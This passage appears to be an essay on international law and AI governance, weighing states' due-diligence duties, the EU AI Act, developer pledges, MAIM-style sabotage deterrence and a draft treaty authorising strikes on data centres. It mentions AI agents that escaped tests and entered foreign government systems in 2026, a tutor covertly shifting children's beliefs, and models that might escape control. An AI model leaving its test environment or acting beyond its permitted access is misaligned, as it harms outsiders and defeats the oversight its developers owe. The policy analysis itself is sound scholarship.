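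Much of the American law on frontier developers comes from individual states. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). International law treats the actions of individual states as those of the United States, so these laws help show that the country is meeting its obligations. It is hard to say whether they would be enough, because no court has applied the standard to AI.

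Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a state breaches it by failing to take reasonable care, not merely because harm occurs. Suppose the United States required good containment and inspected it regularly, but a model still got out through a flaw that nobody could have foreseen and wiped a Peruvian hospital's records. The United States would probably have met its duty. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that the duty to prevent significant harm applies once there is a risk of such harm, even if none has occurred. A state can therefore breach the duty before anyone is hurt.

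The distinction also weakens the excuse that a rival would have done the same. In a 2007 case about the massacre at Srebrenica, the Court held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. It said it didn't matter whether Serbia could have prevented the massacre alone, partly because several states acting together might have managed it. The climate opinion relies on the same passage to explain environmental due diligence. By this reasoning, a government can't skip reasonable precautions because a competitor will skip them too. But the Court awarded Bosnia no compensation, because it couldn't conclude that Serbia would have succeeded had it tried, so a state that breaches its duty may still be able to use the argument about rivals to avoid paying compensation.

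States can agree to stricter rules. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object is liable for the damage it does on the ground, however careful the state was. A Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks at nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and other fields for models of this kind, including strict liability and shared compensation funds. Tran thinks rivalry over AI makes such an arrangement harder to achieve. Without one, the Peruvian hospital may have no claim under international law against the United States if the United States was careful, even if the developer owes the hospital something morally.

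### The right to life and precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, take a different route. They argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI because it may cause human extinction. Their argument combines the right to life with the precautionary principle, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action.
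2. This principle applies to threats to human life in general as well as to the environment.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private firms create.
4. AI may pose a threat of extinction, though nobody knows how likely it is.
5. So states must regulate AI to reduce that threat.

The wording of the first step comes largely from the Rio Declaration of 1992. For the second step, Druzin and colleagues cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and World Trade Organization rules that let states restrict food imports provisionally when the evidence is incomplete. They add that states developed environmental law partly to protect human health. It would be a little strange to require a government to act on an uncertain threat to a wetland but not on one to the people who live near it.

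The third step matters because human rights law binds states but not companies. Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, companies should respect those rights but have no legal duty to do so. States, however, must protect people as well as refrain from killing them. In 1993, two years after experts warned of the danger, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living nearby. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. Druzin and colleagues conclude from such cases that a state must control the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, whoever carries them out.

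The duty also covers threats that don't come from a person. The same court has applied it to mudslides, so it would be hard to argue that a state had no duty because a model was acting by itself.

Druzin and colleagues also want developers to prove that their models are safe before putting them on the market, because developers have most of the relevant information. Häggström asks for something similar on moral grounds. This goes beyond existing law, though. Druzin and colleagues concede that the idea lacks enough international support, and in *Pulp Mills* the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach didn't shift the burden of proof from Argentina to Uruguay.

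Critics of precaution object that it ignores what people lose by waiting. John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, weighs the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI against a danger experts disagree about, and would delay regulation until officials know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a fair argument for doing something, but it doesn't show how much to do. The Rio Declaration mentions only "cost-effective measures", and Schwamborn points out that human rights law also obliges states to let people benefit from science. Requiring developers to contain their tests would fairly easily satisfy both conditions, but a ban on all further training would be much harder to justify.

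One of their arguments skips a step. They support precautionary measures on the grounds that scientific or military goals could never justify losing control of AI and going extinct. That is obviously true, but developers propose to accept a chance of extinction, rather than extinction itself, in exchange for benefits such as new medicines. An outcome can be unacceptable without every risk of it being unacceptable. The legal argument is therefore incomplete without a way to decide which risks are too large, and the right to life doesn't provide one.

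### Where the law is uncertain

Uncertainty about the danger complicates applying both the no-harm rule and the right to life to AI. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice called the risk "indisputably established" and relied on decades of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophe, and experts' estimates of that risk vary widely. But the Court also said that a state breaches its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The intrusions of 2026 and the warnings of developers' own staff seem to meet that test.

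They don't show that states must stop development. The Court expects more care as the probability and seriousness of the harm increase. The possible harm from AI is extremely serious, but its probability is disputed. The most defensible reading is probably that states must investigate the danger, supervise the riskiest work and take precautions that don't cost too much, and must do more if the evidence points to greater danger.

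The harm also has to be significant. In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm. It considers harm significant if it is more than detectable, even if it isn't serious. A low probability of disastrous harm also counts, which strengthens the case for including extinction risks. However, the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. A poisoned reservoir would qualify, and a hospital's loss of its records might if patients suffer. The AI tutor that secretly makes Algerian children less religious probably wouldn't, though Algeria might object that it interferes in the country's internal affairs.

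The Medicare intrusion did little damage, so it may not meet this threshold. Australia might do better to rely on *Corfu Channel*, where the test is whether an act was contrary to a state's rights, with no mention of significant damage. Australia would then have to show that an accidental intrusion by a private company's software was such an act, and that American officials knew or should have known about it.

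Another difficulty is that most of the relevant cases concern the environment. The no-harm rule may be broader, since one of the cases concerned a minefield and lawyers often treat the environmental duty as one application of a general principle. There is less support for applying precaution outside the environment. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it covered only the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite both in their footnotes. The climate opinion has strengthened precaution within environmental law but doesn't extend it to software.

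Computer networks are probably the closest test of whether states accept a broader rule. Coco and Dias report that Finland, France and the Netherlands have said that due diligence applies to states' use of information technology. But Britain said in 2021 that states had so far treated due diligence as a voluntary norm, and that their practice wasn't yet enough to create a specific customary rule for cyberspace. States still disagree about hacking after decades of it, so they are unlikely to have already agreed about training frontier models. Australia's response to OpenAI fits this pattern, because the measures it has announced are mostly aimed at companies.

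The right to life has its own weaknesses as a protection for foreigners. Druzin and colleagues rely on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. They are right that the threat didn't have to be immediate for the Committee to consider it, but the Committee found in 2022 that Australia had not violated the islanders' right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A government accused of ignoring the risk of a catastrophe in the 2030s could also argue that it still has time to act, though that argument won't hold for long if AI progress continues at its recent pace.

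It's also unclear whether a state owes this duty to people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state may be responsible when activities on its territory cause significant damage to people elsewhere. The European Court of Human Rights took a much narrower view in 2024, when it rejected a claim by six young Portuguese people against 32 foreign states over their emissions. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice accepted that human rights treaties can apply outside a state's territory but declined to decide exactly when.

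Which states are bound also depends on the treaty. Peru has ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, but the United States has not. The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but has long held that the treaty does not apply abroad. China has signed but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues can reply that the right to life is also customary law, which binds all states. But they would then have to show that states generally accept a customary duty to protect foreigners from uncertain technological dangers, and they have shown such a duty only for pollution and a few similar hazards.

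The article is therefore better as an argument for what the law should be than as a description of what it is. Its argument is strongest for people inside the state. An American citizen has a fairly good case that her government must at least study a danger that many experts take seriously and supervise the companies that may be causing it. The villager has a weaker legal claim to the same protection, though it's hard to see why the moral claim should be any weaker.

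### What states and developers have agreed about AI

Governments and developers have also made agreements specifically about AI. These agreements differ mainly in whom they bind and how much they leave to the parties' judgment.

| Agreement or law | Who is bound | To do what | What is left to the state or firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | How to deal with private firms; national security and defence |
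| Seoul commitments (2024) | No one legally; sixteen developers at first, and more later, made the promise | Set limits on severe risk, and hold back models that would exceed them | Each developer chooses its own limits |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | No one | Assess the evidence; meet and talk | All decisions |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any firm that puts such a model on the EU market | Document the model; for the most capable, also test it, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Whether to enter the EU market; military uses |
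| US–China dialogue (September 2026) | Two governments, politically | Discuss AI and use a channel for incidents | All decisions about development |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No one legally; six companies signed | Adopt internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Most of the content, and whether to comply |

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject, and countries outside Europe can join. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, but a signature doesn't bind a state to carry out a treaty that it hasn't ratified. Druzin and colleagues criticise the convention for not specifically addressing extinction. It does require each party to assess whether it needs "a moratorium or ban" on uses of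 AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. However, each government judges for itself which uses are incompatible, and the provision doesn't require it to ban them.

The EU's AI Act is much more demanding, and it binds firms directly. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which frontier models passed some time ago. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The rules took effect in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce them on new models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus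 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law passed this summer postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Druzin and colleagues say that the Act, too, fails to confront the risk of extinction directly. This is a little unfair. Although the Act doesn't use the word "extinction", its preamble mentions problems of controlling models among the systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's 2025 code of practice, which requires them to assess the risk of losing control.

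These powers apply to OpenAI and DeepSeek as much as to Mistral, provided that they offer their models in the EU. The Act mostly sets conditions for access to the EU's own market, as every country does for imported cars. American officials sometimes describe such rules as an attack on their sovereignty, a complaint that would be stronger if the EU claimed authority over what Americans build for themselves. A developer that dislikes the conditions can stay out, but it would lose a very large market. The Act exists to protect people in the EU. A Peruvian clinic may benefit if a developer makes its model safer for everyone in order to sell it in Germany, but the clinic can't ask the Commission to act on its behalf.

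Developers have made broader but less binding promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to "not develop or deploy" a model at all if they couldn't keep it below them. This is one of the few international texts that covers giving up development as well as release. But each company defines its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its earlier pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Seoul promises, even if its reasons were good, but no government or injured person could sue over it.

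The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is newer and less ambitious on this point. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. He said that he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026) reports. Even a determined overseer would struggle to enforce the accord. An outside auditor could still do some good, since OpenAI missed warning signs that an outsider might have caught. But the companies made their promise to an American president, so it gives an Australian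 agency no obvious claim to see an audit.

The other two arrangements oblige governments to do little more than talk. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government's statement instead called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). A working incident channel would still be useful, because a state that detects a foreign model in its systems needs someone to call before it concludes that it is under attack. The channel would also help both governments meet any duty they have to notify each other, but it would not help Australia.

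In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel and its global dialogue, both limited to non-military AI. The panel has forty members and can't tell governments what to do, but its findings might still matter in law. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science and said that new knowledge can raise the standard of care. If the UN panel reported that a certain kind of training was likely to produce models that escape, a government that permitted it without safeguards would find it much harder to plead uncertainty.

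### Whether any binding rule limits training

No treaty limits the size of a training run or requires states to license training in general. Some people want a treaty that would set such a limit and back it with force.

The binding texts on AI mostly don't apply to research and development inside a lab. The Council of Europe convention doesn't cover research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception would be important if governments used it, since the tests of 2026 interfered with outsiders in several countries. The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it affects training indirectly. A developer that plans to sell in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen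 before training ends, and it has to consider risks early if it wants to pass the later tests. But a model that an American developer trained and used only for its own research would probably fall outside the Act, however dangerous it was.

Treaties on particular weapons come closer to limiting what states and developers may do with frontier models. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons forbid states to develop such weapons or help anyone else do so, and the chemical convention requires states to prohibit the same conduct by people and companies on their territory. A government that trained a model to design new nerve agents as weapons would almost certainly break the chemical convention. A company would not break it merely by training a general model that turned out to be good at chemistry.

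That leaves the no-harm rule, which binds every state that hosts a developer and applies to both training and release. It doesn't set a limit on model size, but it can require a government to make developers take precautions against a known danger and, in principle, to stop a particular run if no reasonable precaution would be enough. It is somewhat uncertain whether the rule covers harm done by software. If it does, this summer's events have changed what it requires, because American officials can no longer plausibly say, as they could in June, that they had no idea an agent might leave a test and enter a foreign government's website. If it happens again because nobody required a developer to monitor its tests, the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment against Albania will be an uncomfortable precedent for the United States.

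## Who may enforce the duty, and by what means

In December 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 for the ships and the sailors. Albania refused, and the two governments settled only in 1992, for $2 million. A ruling against the United States might be even harder to enforce, because enforcement falls to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. It used that veto in 1986, after losing a case to Nicaragua.

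Outsiders would have to rely mostly on governments to enforce the duty. The means range from ordinary regulation to bombing, and a government with the right to use one may not have the right to use a more forceful one.

### The developer's own government

The American government has the clearest authority over American developers. It can license, inspect, fine or close them, even if they have not yet wronged anyone. It also has police and courts in the country, unlike a foreigner who objects to a data centre in Texas.

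The American government may lack a motive to enforce the duty. It gets taxes, weapons and prestige from the same models that endanger outsiders, and outsiders can't vote it out. It could reduce this problem without giving foreigners any authority over Americans. Congress could let a Peruvian clinic sue an American developer on the same terms as a clinic in Ohio. It could also require officials to warn a foreign government within days of learning that an AI agent had entered that government's systems. Both laws would be American decisions, so Walzer would have no reason to object to them.

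### Refusing to buy and refusing to sell

A state needs little justification for keeping a foreign model out of its own market. No developer has a claim to customers in Peru, for example, and Walzer would leave the choice to Peruvians. The EU already has this power over models sold in its market. An excluded developer loses sales but can still build what it likes.

For the same reason, the measure does nothing about criminals abroad or a model that the developer uses only internally. Peru's market is also too small to change a developer's plans. Governments may cite safety when they want to protect local companies. One way to tell is to check whether they hold those companies to the same rule.

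Suppliers could do more by refusing to sell. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and chipmakers depend on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, produces. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes these supply chains as so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. A supplier needs no authority over a buyer to refuse a sale, just as a locksmith may turn away a customer who has announced a burglary, and probably should. So far, though, the Dutch government has restricted sales mainly to China and largely under American pressure, which helps the United States, already the leader in AI.

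### Economic pressure and countermeasures

Sanctions go further, because their purpose is to change what another state does at home. Walzer allows some economic pressure. He says that drawing the line "is sure to be difficult" but doesn't try to draw it, since most of his critics were defending actual violence. He mentions that Black South African activists were asking for measures such as an economic boycott, and he doesn't object.

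His reasons suggest drawing the line partly by what the pressure is meant to achieve. If Brazil threatens tariffs until American developers contain their tests, it is asking Americans to stop endangering Brazilians, but if it uses the same threat to make Americans rewrite their constitution, it is trying to govern them. The severity of the sanctions matters too. The UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s caused great hardship for people who had no say in their government's weapons programmes.

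Lawyers distinguish two kinds of pressure. *Retorsion* is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as cancelling aid, and a state hardly needs a reason for it. A *countermeasure* would normally break an obligation, such as a treaty promise to cooperate, but is lawful as a response to another state's breach. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the injured state must first call on the other to comply and, unless the matter is urgent, offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It must aim at compliance rather than punishment, and it can't involve force.

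Suppose American officials learn that another agent is inside an Australian portal and keep quiet about it. Australia could demand that the United States require better monitoring and, if it refused, suspend some cooperation that Australia owed it. Australia wouldn't need a court's permission, but it would itself be in breach if a court later found that the United States had broken no obligation. That makes such countermeasures risky where the law is unsettled, as it is for AI. It is also unclear who may take them before anyone has been injured, because the Commission left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures for the sake of others.

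Economic pressure works best for large economies against small ones, and developers train most frontier models in the two largest, the United States and China. Australia relies on the United States for its defence and would hesitate to apply such pressure, and Peru has less economic leverage than Australia. A few dozen such countries acting together might have some influence, especially if the EU joined them.

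### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers what states will probably do rather than what they are entitled to do. It argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because a rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, a standoff the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

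The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers won't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state disrupts its rival's AI project before it succeeds rather than retaliating afterward. The threat can deter even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

The clearest trigger for disruption is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and build their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja think a huge fleet of AIs doing this in a rival state would clearly justify it. They set no standard of proof. Each government acts on its own spies' reports when it perceives an imminent threat, though rivals might later agree to inspections of data centres and checks on chip locations.

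The safeguards consist mostly of communication and gradual escalation. States would discuss which projects they would not tolerate, and would begin with mild interference before doing serious damage. They would also avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals saw the protection as a drastic step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar escalation ladder, from cyberattacks through tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip factories. On its account, the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects, but states could deliberately improve both abilities.

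Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, point out that a state that gives in loses its programme, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the state does carry on. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less alarming methods. It would also reveal its intentions by ignoring every warning. Their reply is sensible, but these effects are weaker than the word "deterrence" suggests, because a state that slows down and chooses other methods may still build superintelligence.

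Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney doubt either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when they are only months apart, and reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years, and that states could agree on earlier warning lines.

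According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, this exchange depends on rivals being able to detect and interrupt AI progress at some point early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems. Nobody knows whether such a point exists.

Rehman and colleagues also worry that a government with poor intelligence would attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race itself. That is partly true, since frightened governments may attack regardless of what anyone recommends. But a government that has publicly declared sabotage legitimate will find it easier to order an attack. The danger could also grow. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but temporary, and warns that if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

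The moral argument for MAIM is weaker than the strategic one. Rehman and colleagues call the threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats are self-defence, because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and suggest that others could consider its project an act of war. Walzer's definition of aggression, however, requires force or an imminent threat of it, and a training run is neither. European governments once fought wars to stop a neighbour from becoming too powerful, but Walzer thought that a rival's growing power gave them no right to attack.

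He might still accept mild sabotage, because he wanted a more permissive theory for force short of war. Interrupting a training run with malicious software needn't hurt anybody. If the run already breached the host state's duty of care, and the host had ignored a demand to stop it, the interruption might qualify as a countermeasure. The argument for that would be stronger if engineers could restart the run from a saved copy than if the interruption wrecked the chips.

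MAIM would do little to enforce the duty not to harm outsiders in general. It protects states with good hackers from being dominated, and might protect a villager in Peru by accident. If a developer published weights that helped terrorists make nerve gas, no great power would feel its survival threatened, so MAIM would give nobody a reason to act.

### Walzer's conditions for striking first

Bombing a data centre would kill people, perhaps night staff and guards, and could start a war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer lets a state strike first in some cases. He thought the traditional standard, which the American statesman Daniel Webster set out in the 1840s, was too strict, since it required a threat so immediate that it left no moment for deliberation. Walzer asks instead for three things:

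- a manifest intent to injure;
- enough active preparation to make that intent a real danger;
- a situation in which waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly increases the risk.

He thought Israel met these conditions in June 1967. Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and moved its army into Sinai, and its president had spoken of destroying Israel.

A state training a dangerous model easily meets part of the condition about preparation. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Foreigners can therefore see the building, but they may not know what it is for. The same chips can train a model for use as a weapon or as a chemistry tutor, whereas an army massing on a border has few innocent purposes.

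Whether waiting greatly increases the risk depends on disputed facts. If a finished model could escape or disable other countries' defences within days, a later strike might be useless. If a recursion would take months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, rivals would have time to sabotage it, but also to negotiate or cut off the supply of chips. Evidence of a slow recursion therefore makes MAIM look more workable, but also makes it harder to argue that only force would help. A strike on a Chinese data centre could also start a nuclear war, which a villager in Peru might reasonably fear more than the model inside it.

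The condition about intent is the hardest to meet. Governments and developers want profits, medicines and military strength, and a model that escaped would be a disaster for them too. A government would show intent if it announced that it would use its model to disarm its neighbours. A chief executive's admission that AI might kill everyone shows only that he knows about a danger.

Read strictly, then, Walzer's test would forbid a strike even if a catastrophe were nearly certain, as long as nobody meant it to happen. That seems too strict. Nozick imagines a villain who throws an innocent man down a well onto someone at the bottom. The falling man intends no harm, but he will crush the person below unless that person destroys him first with a ray gun. Nozick thinks such "innocent threats" need different principles from the usual ban on violence against the innocent, though he doesn't supply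 them. If shooting is ever permissible here, self-defence can't always require an attacker who means harm. A state that ignores repeated warnings is also less innocent than the falling man, because it knowingly keeps endangering others.

Dropping the condition altogether would be a mistake, however, because hostile intent is also evidence. When a government has promised to destroy its neighbour and has sent its army to the border, the neighbour has good evidence that an attack is coming. Without such a promise, other states would need equally good evidence of another kind, such as reports from engineers inside the project, test results confirmed by independent experts, and a refusal to stop or admit inspectors after a specific warning. No training run is publicly known to have produced evidence like that. The intrusions of 2026 did limited damage and gave nobody grounds for bombing OpenAI.

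### A treaty with force behind it

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *TIME* that countries which agreed to stop frontier development should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In November 2025 members of MIRI's technical governance team turned a similar idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Abecassis is the same critic who doubted that MAIM would work.

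The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek used about three times the treaty's limit to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone who owned more than 16 top-end chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Governments would also ban research that made general AI models more capable.

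Article XII of the draft covers "Protective Actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on hardware. A member could take them if it had credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the coalition, was breaking or about to break the limits in order to develop or deploy superintelligence. The draft elsewhere presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission has this aim, although the wording of Article XII seems to require intent. A government that secretly trained a large medical model would therefore be treated as building superintelligence.

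This replaces Walzer's intent to injure with an intent to build, inferred from whether a numerical limit is exceeded. Scher and colleagues defend the limit as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which no one can reliably predict before training. That defense is fairly persuasive between members, who would know the limit and would have agreed to the consequences of exceeding it.

The draft doesn't define "credible evidence", but says such evidence would come from intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, inspections and members' own declarations. A member accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for others to wait for a ruling before they act. Except in emergencies, members should also try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first.

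Any action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and members couldn't use it to take territory or change a regime. They would have to state publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and the coalition's Executive Council would review the action afterwards. Civilians would get less protection than Walzer calls for. Members would minimise harm to them "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", whereas Walzer expects soldiers to accept some sacrifice to spare them.

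The review has a serious flaw, because the Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus. If China bombed a data centre in another country without good reason, it could apparently block any finding against itself. Surprise inspections would also require consensus, although each country would keep its own intelligence operation to watch the other. Scher and colleagues think the agreement couldn't work without both powers and has to reflect their weight. They are probably right, but the agreement's other members would be trusting the judgment of the two states most able to attack them.

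States that never joined would have a stronger complaint, since they didn't consent to the treaty's terms. The draft treaty relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether that ever allows a first strike, and a training run is much further from an armed attack than troops at a border. Coalition members could promise not to call one another's strikes aggression, but they couldn't make that promise on behalf of the country they hit. The treaty would add little justification for striking a non-member, and an attacker would still need to meet something like Walzer's conditions.

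Scher and colleagues cite precedents, including the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet software that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that governments are willing to use force and sabotage, but don't establish that they have a right to. Critics may also ask why a treaty should mention force at all, when similar agreements leave it implicit. Scher and colleagues answer that an explicit threat deters better, and that writing it down allows the treaty to limit the use of force. A more immediate obstacle, which they admit, is that neither Washington nor Beijing wants such a treaty. They suggest working towards it in stages, beginning with transparency.

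### Walzer's warning about a global authority

Walzer distrusted plans that gave enforcement to "global bureaucrats". He wrote that one can't simply "proclaim a list of rights and then look around for armed men". Part of his reason was that he thought politics depends on a shared history and a kind of friendship, which hardly exist on a global scale. He also feared that global brutality would be more effective than local brutality, since it would leave no refuge and no other examples.

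The point about friendship is a weak objection to a body that deals only with AI training, since American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's missiles without sharing a common life. Walzer conceded that even his own exceptions to non-intervention needed some outside enforcement.

His worry about refuge is harder to dismiss. Under the draft, a dissident could still flee from one member state to another, and members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers. But an AI researcher who thought the ban was a mistake would have nowhere to continue her work, because members would forbid it at home and try to prevent it everywhere else. Officials might interview her and track where she worked. Few people pity a chemist who faces similar limits on making nerve gas, but the researcher has a stronger complaint because her work might have turned out to be harmless and useful.

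Countries can usually learn from each other's bad policies, and they lose that chance under a single global rule. The loss matters less when a bad policy could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it. This is a reason for a global rule on the few kinds of AI that might pose this risk, but not on the rest.

The body's powers might not stay limited, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, after five years someone could match a run of 10²⁴ operations with about 4 × 10²¹ (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵), which is below the level where monitoring begins. Officials would have to keep lowering the limits until they were watching ordinary people's computers. The draft also bans research, largely for this reason, but that ban requires its own inspectors. The head of the technical body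 could also tighten the rules for thirty days without the Council's approval.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison depends on the forecast being right, and Patell and Guest, for example, doubt that even a state could gain so large an advantage. Most of Walzer's warning seems not to apply to a body that stays limited to one technology. To keep it limited, members would need a way to challenge each new power it takes on, preferably before judges whom the United States and China didn't choose.

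### Enforcers that build such models themselves

Most of the states best able to stop a dangerous project have similar projects of their own. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Casting the First Stone* (2006) that people can lose the standing to condemn an act if they have done the same thing themselves, even when the condemnation is true. If American officials denounced a Chinese training run while a Californian company carried out a larger one, Chinese officials could fairly question their standing to do so.

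A state with dangerous AI projects of its own is not automatically disqualified from acting against another state's, because stopping someone is different from condemning him. A drunk driver who takes another drunk driver's keys is a hypocrite, but he makes pedestrians safer, and they have no reason to want the keys returned.

A state that conducts dangerous training runs itself will find it much harder to claim that force against a rival is a last resort. If the United States fears what frontier training could do, it can stop its own most dangerous runs, or offer to stop them if China does the same. A government that bombs a rival's data centre before making that offer has skipped an obvious alternative. Its motives would also be suspect, since the strike would not only reduce the risk but also leave it with the best models in the world.

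Under MAIM, fear of sabotage by the other side may slow both sides down, but neither accepts a rule. The draft treaty does better, because it would bind the United States and China to the same ban they enforced. In that respect it is fairer than the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their arsenals in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. But it would let people keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already passed the limit by mid-2025. Many of those are American or Chinese, so the two enforcers would keep some of their lead.

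Countries such as Peru have no frontier projects, so nobody could accuse them of bombing a competitor. They lack the means to carry out a strike, but they could still judge strikes by others. The draft allows the Executive Council to admit more members and leaves the choice of members to negotiation. If several countries without frontier developers had seats, and a state under review couldn't vote on its own case, some of the people judging a strike would have nothing to gain from destroying a rival's chips.
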